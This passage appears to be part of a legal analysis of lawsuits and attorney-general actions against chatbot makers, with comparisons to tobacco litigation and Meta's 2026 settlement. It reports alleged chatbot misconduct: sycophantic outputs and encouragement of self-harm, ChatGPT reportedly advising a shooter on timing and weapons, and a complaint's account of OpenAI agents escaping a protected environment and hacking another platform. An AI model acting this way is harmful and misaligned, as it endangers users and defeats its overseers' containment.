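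The critics are probably right that the output is speech. A law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would raise a First Amendment problem, whatever goes on inside the model. But treating the output as speech would not have ended Garcia's case. A claim about a missing age check does not obviously punish anyone for speaking, and the law already holds people liable for some speech, such as fraud and defamation. Goldman answers that an app's design is itself expression. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because expression does not lose its protection by being engaging.

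Judges have since mostly avoided the question. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his defamation suit against Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and postponed the novel issues, including Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built bias against him into the model. Starbuck said he had learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery.

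The dispute over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University may force a court to go further. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI. Martin reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT told the gunman what time and place would bring the most victims, and what gun and ammunition to use. OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360. Joshi replied that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

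### What each kind of evidence proves

Most of the material so far on what the companies knew is allegation, and commentators often confuse what plaintiffs allege with what anyone has shown.

In an amended complaint in October 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. They also alleged that it had loosened the model's rules on suicide so that the model would stay in the conversation rather than refuse the subject. OpenAI has published versions of these rules, so anyone can compare the wording. Only internal records or testimony could show why the company changed it and whether anyone there objected.

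Conway's ruling on Google shows how little a plaintiff has to allege. Garcia alleged that in 2021, before Character.AI existed, Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and that Google had decided not to launch the chatbot. Based on this, Conway found it plausible that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman points out that Conway could not consider whether either company had since fixed the problem.

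The Florida Attorney General is unusually frank about the limits of the state's evidence. The complaint against OpenAI pleads only the company's public statements on personal knowledge. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

Public statements are better evidence because nobody can dispute that the company made them. Garcia (2025), in testimony to the Senate, cited two interviews that Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer gave in 2023. Such remarks can show what a founder wanted the product to be, but rarely what the company had found out about its harms. Whistleblowers can provide more direct evidence of what the company knew. Bernard and Hendrix describe how the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite several whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that the company should have known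 of the dangers and rushed out models with too little testing. Former employees can testify to what happened in a meeting and tell lawyers which documents to ask for, but the defence can cross-examine them about a grudge or about events after they left.

Documents from discovery would matter most, but these suits do not appear to have made public any that show what a chatbot maker knew about harm to its users. The closest example is an April 2026 order by a San Francisco judge, in a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. The order required OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Those logs contain his exchanges with the chatbot and do not show what OpenAI's managers knew.

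They might still count as knowledge if a court accepts that a company knows what its software detects. Seeborg came close to accepting this in *Bouck*. When Meta said that software had reviewed the scam ads, he replied that a company cannot plead ignorance just because it had a program review them first. Goldman finds this reasoning superficial because Seeborg never asked when a machine can be said to know something. The answer matters to chatbot makers such as OpenAI, which says ChatGPT offered help to Adam Raine, a suicidal user, more than 100 times.

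*Garcia* was the case most likely to produce internal documents early. After Conway's order, MLex reported that the plaintiffs would want to question executives at Character.AI and Google about what they knew of the risks, and when. Both sides also expected to argue the speech question again at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The case settled in January 2026 without a final ruling on whether the output was speech, a test of the inference about Google, or a public record like the one Minnesota insisted on when it settled with the tobacco companies.

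### Warnings in public

Cigarette makers hid what they knew about addiction, but the leaders of AI companies have talked about the dangers of their technology for years. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits based a lawsuit on those warnings, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

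Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits accept these warnings as accurate and base their case on them. The complaint opens with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later.

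The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices they call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. The suit is unlikely to succeed, because no statute plainly forbids building superintelligence and a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. When the suit was reported, no court had ruled on it and none of the companies had responded.

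When a company has openly warned of a danger, it is harder to claim that it deceived the public about that danger. It would be hard to persuade a jury that Altman concealed the risk of human extinction, for example. But the families and the states complain that companies presented an everyday chatbot as safe for children or for people in distress. A company that is candid about superintelligence can still mislead people about a homework helper, so the warnings are a weak defence to those deception claims.

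Recklessness means going ahead despite a known serious risk, and in many states it can lead to punitive damages. Florida already accuses Altman personally of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". His warnings help plaintiffs show that he took the possibility of grave harm seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that he knew a flattering chatbot could deepen a teenager's despair, which a jury would want to see. The warnings are more relevant to the nonprofits' suit, because those plaintiffs want to prevent the same danger the executives described.

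Warnings have also helped a chatbot maker in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that Quinn Emanuel discusses, OpenAI won in May 2025 partly because its disclaimers meant that no reasonable reader would have taken ChatGPT's false statement as fact. The judge also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent. That reasoning may not carry over to a suicide case, because a disclaimer about accuracy can lead a reader to discount a false statement but does little for someone in a crisis.

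A company's legal protection also depends on whom it warned. On November 10, two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Securities law punishes companies that leave out serious risks, so the warning protects Anthropic against claims by its shareholders. It would do little to answer a failure-to-warn claim, since hardly any chatbot users read securities filings first.

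## State attorneys general: from warning letters to lawsuits and settlements

Before suing, state attorneys general warned chatbot makers in three main letters between August and December 2025. Such a letter puts a company on notice, which makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance if someone sues later, but it creates no new legal duty.

### Three letters

On August 25, 2025, the attorneys general of 44 states and territories wrote to the heads of the main chatbot makers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and Character Technologies, and of companion apps such as Chai and Replika. They complained most about Meta, whose internal documents had allowed its chatbots to flirt and play out romances with children as young as eight (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They blamed slow regulators in part for the harm social media did to children, and added,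 "Lesson learned." But they asked for no particular safeguard and set no deadline. In its press release, the association acknowledged that they had proposed no specific enforcement and called the letter a notification.

The letter ends, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." A company that has received it will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about harm to children. According to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, Replika replied that it had designed its app only for adults and enforced an age limit at sign-up. That reply answers the complaint only if the age limit keeps children out.

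Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware sent the September 5 letter to OpenAI alone. They had a power over the company that other attorneys general lacked, because OpenAI was a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. It needed their approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its mission as well as its shareholders' interests. According to the Associated Press' *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025), they cited Adam Raine's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and wrote that whatever safeguards OpenAI had "did not work". Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* notes that they reminded the board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review".

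OpenAI responded within weeks by promising parental controls and starting work on software to predict a user's age. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta welcomed these steps but noted that the company had a reason beyond safety to please him. In late October both officials let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps its safety committee under the nonprofit and gives that committee an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's safety decisions. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include at least two nonprofit directors who do not also sit on the company's board. These conditions concern who makes decisions at OpenAI and do not settle how ChatGPT should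 answer a suicidal teenager.

The third letter, dated December 9, went to the same companies as the August one and was far more demanding. Forty-two attorneys general signed it, and the Iowa Attorney General (2025) posted the full text. They objected to "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter users or reinforce their anger and doubts, and to "delusional" ones, which are false or likely to mislead. They linked chatbots to six deaths, and asked the companies to commit to sixteen changes by January 16, 2026. Among other things, the companies were to:

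- test models for these outputs before release, and publish the results;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where the user types;
- recall a product if they could not stop its dangerous outputs;
- submit to outside audits that state and federal regulators could review;
- keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue;
- tell users directly when a chatbot had exposed them to harmful outputs.

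The definition of "delusional" is so broad that no company could promise to eliminate everything it covers. It includes any output in which a chatbot presents itself as human, which Character.AI's characters often do, and read literally, it includes every factual mistake. The passage on training is more useful as evidence that companies had notice of a problem. The attorneys general pointed out that developers train models on users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, which can make the models more sycophantic. They cited a post from that May in which OpenAI had acknowledged the problem.

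OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

The signatories had written only that the companies might be breaking state law. Bonta was not among them, according to the list in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). On the day of the deadline, he accused xAI of already violating the law through sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model and demanded that it stop immediately, as reported in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

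### Eleven states go to court

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, a day after the company and Megan Garcia announced their settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot-harm case by any state. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Russell Coleman accuses the company and its two founders of calling children's safety a "top priority" while their chatbots exposed children to sexual role-play and encouraged self-harm. Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, but Coleman says a child can get around the restriction by entering a false date of birth.

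He also quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, on why Google had not released their earlier chatbot. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worried about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. Coleman treats this as proof that the founders knew of the psychological dangers. The remark shows that Shazeer knew Google considered a release risky, but he doesn't mention children or emotional dependence in it.

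Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. He brought deceptive-practices, product liability and negligence claims, and asked for civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, which prosecutors opened after reading the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the two alleged gunmen in the complaint to seek real-world support, KAFE reported.

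Less than two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had jointly subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. The company promised to respond "constructively". Attorneys general can demand documents before filing a lawsuit, which gives them an advantage over families, who usually have to sue and survive a motion to dismiss first.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. The suits are no longer only about vulnerable users, because the states also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life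 to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

Filing separately helps a state keep its case in state court. A company can often move a suit to federal court when the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen of any state, so OpenAI cannot use that rule here. But a win in one state's court, such as Iowa's, does not bind a judge in another, such as Arizona.

California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of deceptive safety claims and called it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health, and a court can make the defendant pay to repair the harm. States used this theory against opioid makers with mixed results. Oklahoma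 won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson, but the state's supreme court threw out the judgment in 2021. Bonta's deception claim is stronger than his nuisance claim.

Of the eleven states that have sued a chatbot maker, all but Kansas had signed the August letter, the December letter or both. Those ten can therefore argue that they told the companies their concerns months before suing.

### How a deception claim works

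The central claim in most of these suits is that the company misled consumers about safety. Among other statements, Florida challenges a LinkedIn advertisement, quoted by PPC Land, in which OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT came with "always-on teen safety protections" and extra parental controls.

Florida first has to prove that OpenAI said this to consumers, which is easy because the advertisement was public. It then has to show that the statement would mislead a reasonable parent, perhaps with evidence that the protections failed in long conversations or that a child could avoid them by lying about his age. The statement must also matter to the parent's decision, such as whether to let a 14-year-old have an account. In most states, an attorney general can win by proving these three things, without finding a parent who relied on the advertisement or proving that ChatGPT caused a particular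 child's death. A judge can then impose a penalty for each violation and order the company to stop making the claim.

Kentucky seeks at least $2,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 accounts as one violation, the total would be at least $20 million. Courts have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as a violation, so the penalty for the same conduct can range from trivial to ruinous.

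A deception claim also largely avoids the two defences that chatbot makers raise when families sue. Section 230 does not protect OpenAI's advertisement because OpenAI wrote it, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

The claim has its own weaknesses. Florida also objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a judge could dismiss as too vague to be false. The LinkedIn advertisement is more specific, but OpenAI can say that it was literally true because the protections existed. Florida would then have to prove that "always-on" implied they would work. The complaint also cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. That is relevant to claims about accuracy, but it is almost no evidence of whether the teen protections worked.

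Proof of injury matters again when states add other claims. Kentucky calls Character.AI's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, and unfairness usually requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Florida's product-liability and negligence claims require proof that ChatGPT caused harm.

Most states that sued tobacco companies sought to recover medical spending, so they had to show how much of it was due to smoking, which epidemiologists could estimate. No state appears to have calculated what chatbots cost its Medicaid programme. The chatbot suits are closer to the consumer-fraud claims that Minnesota included in its 1994 tobacco suit. Deception is easier to prove than medical costs, but a deception award can't be based on billions of dollars in hospital bills.

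Levy reports that OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying its teen version reduces exposure to self-harm and sexual content. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or practical tasks, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average can include a small number of children who talk to it for hours, and the states are worried about those children. The teen version's safeguards are a better answer, since the states have to prove that what OpenAI said about them was misleading.

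No court appears to have decided the merits of any state's suit against a chatbot maker. One defendant, Character Technologies, is in bankruptcy and may be unable to pay even if it loses. On October 14, the day eight states sued OpenAI, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Kwame Raoul warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. A state can normally keep enforcing its consumer laws against a bankrupt company, but it cannot simply collect a penalty, so Kentucky would have to wait alongside other creditors.

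The company then planned to auction its platform and its users' chat histories on December 1. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, reports that the platform had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that the plan did not require the buyer to protect the chats. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Tobacco companies never posed this problem because they stayed solvent and held no intimate record of their customers' lives.

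### The social media verdicts and Meta's settlement

Social media companies are further along in this process. In March 2026, two juries ruled against them within two days. A Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. A Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman $6 million in the addiction case against Meta and Google. New Mexico did not have to prove what the apps had done to any particular child, as the woman's lawyers had to do for her, and its penalties grew with the number of violations. In August, a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to repair the harm to young people.

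California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in Oakland in August. The trial was due to last until October, but on August 26, less than ten days in, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing.

News reports give different totals for the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar obligations. Levy's figure of $18 billion probably includes a separate deal with Texas. The guaranteed sum is the best one to compare with tobacco, because Meta may never owe the rest. The terms also needed court approval, which the parties had requested but not received when they announced the deal.

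| | Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | Meta settlement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | About $206 billion forecast over 25 years, continuing as long as the companies sell cigarettes | About $12 billion guaranteed over 10 years |
| Average per year | About $8 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Main restrictions | Marketing, especially to young people | Teenagers' use of the apps |
| Competitors | State laws made outsiders join or put money in escrow | Meta pays more and tightens its limits if rivals are bound too |
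| Transparency | Companies published their litigation documents | An independent auditor reports to the states |

By about 2018, the states had received an average of about $6 billion a year from tobacco companies, five times Meta's guaranteed payments of $1.2 billion a year. Adjusting for inflation since 1998 would widen the gap. Several companies shared the tobacco payments, while Meta pays alone. But Meta can afford it, since $1.2 billion is a little over two days of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

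New Mexico's separate case is the best argument that the other states settled cheaply. Its fund alone comes to about $270 per resident, compared with roughly $40 for the guaranteed part of the national deal. But the other states avoided the risk of losing at trial, and Meta can appeal a court order but not its own settlement.

The Meta deal does more than the tobacco agreement to change the product. Cigarette makers raised their prices to cover the payments and kept selling nearly the same cigarette. Meta has to restrict teenagers' access at night, limit their daily use, hide like counts by default, and let them switch from a personalised feed to a chronological one. Jennifer King of Stanford points out that Meta does not have to remove infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, Garcia's lawyer, objects that the deal relies too heavily on parents' supervision.

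Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set degree of accuracy. EFF has long opposed such age checks because a company cannot identify children without also checking adults, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous. States that want chatbot makers to verify ages will face the same objection, which may be more serious for chatbots because people tell them things they would not post on Instagram.

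An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not otherwise bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the reports to stay confidential. If so, the public will learn much less about Meta than it learned about the tobacco companies, whose documents anyone can search.

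The terms on competitors may matter most for OpenAI. The states collect the extra $5 billion only if Meta's rivals settle, become subject to equivalent laws, or comply voluntarily and let someone verify it. This gives the states a financial reason to sue TikTok, YouTube and Snap or to pass laws that bind them. Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. OpenAI is already asking for something similar. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Levy that it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

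A settlement with the states would not end OpenAI's other cases. Meta's deal leaves the suits by individuals and school districts in place, much as the 1998 agreement left smokers free to sue. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to limit the damage from those suits, but that "it won't work."
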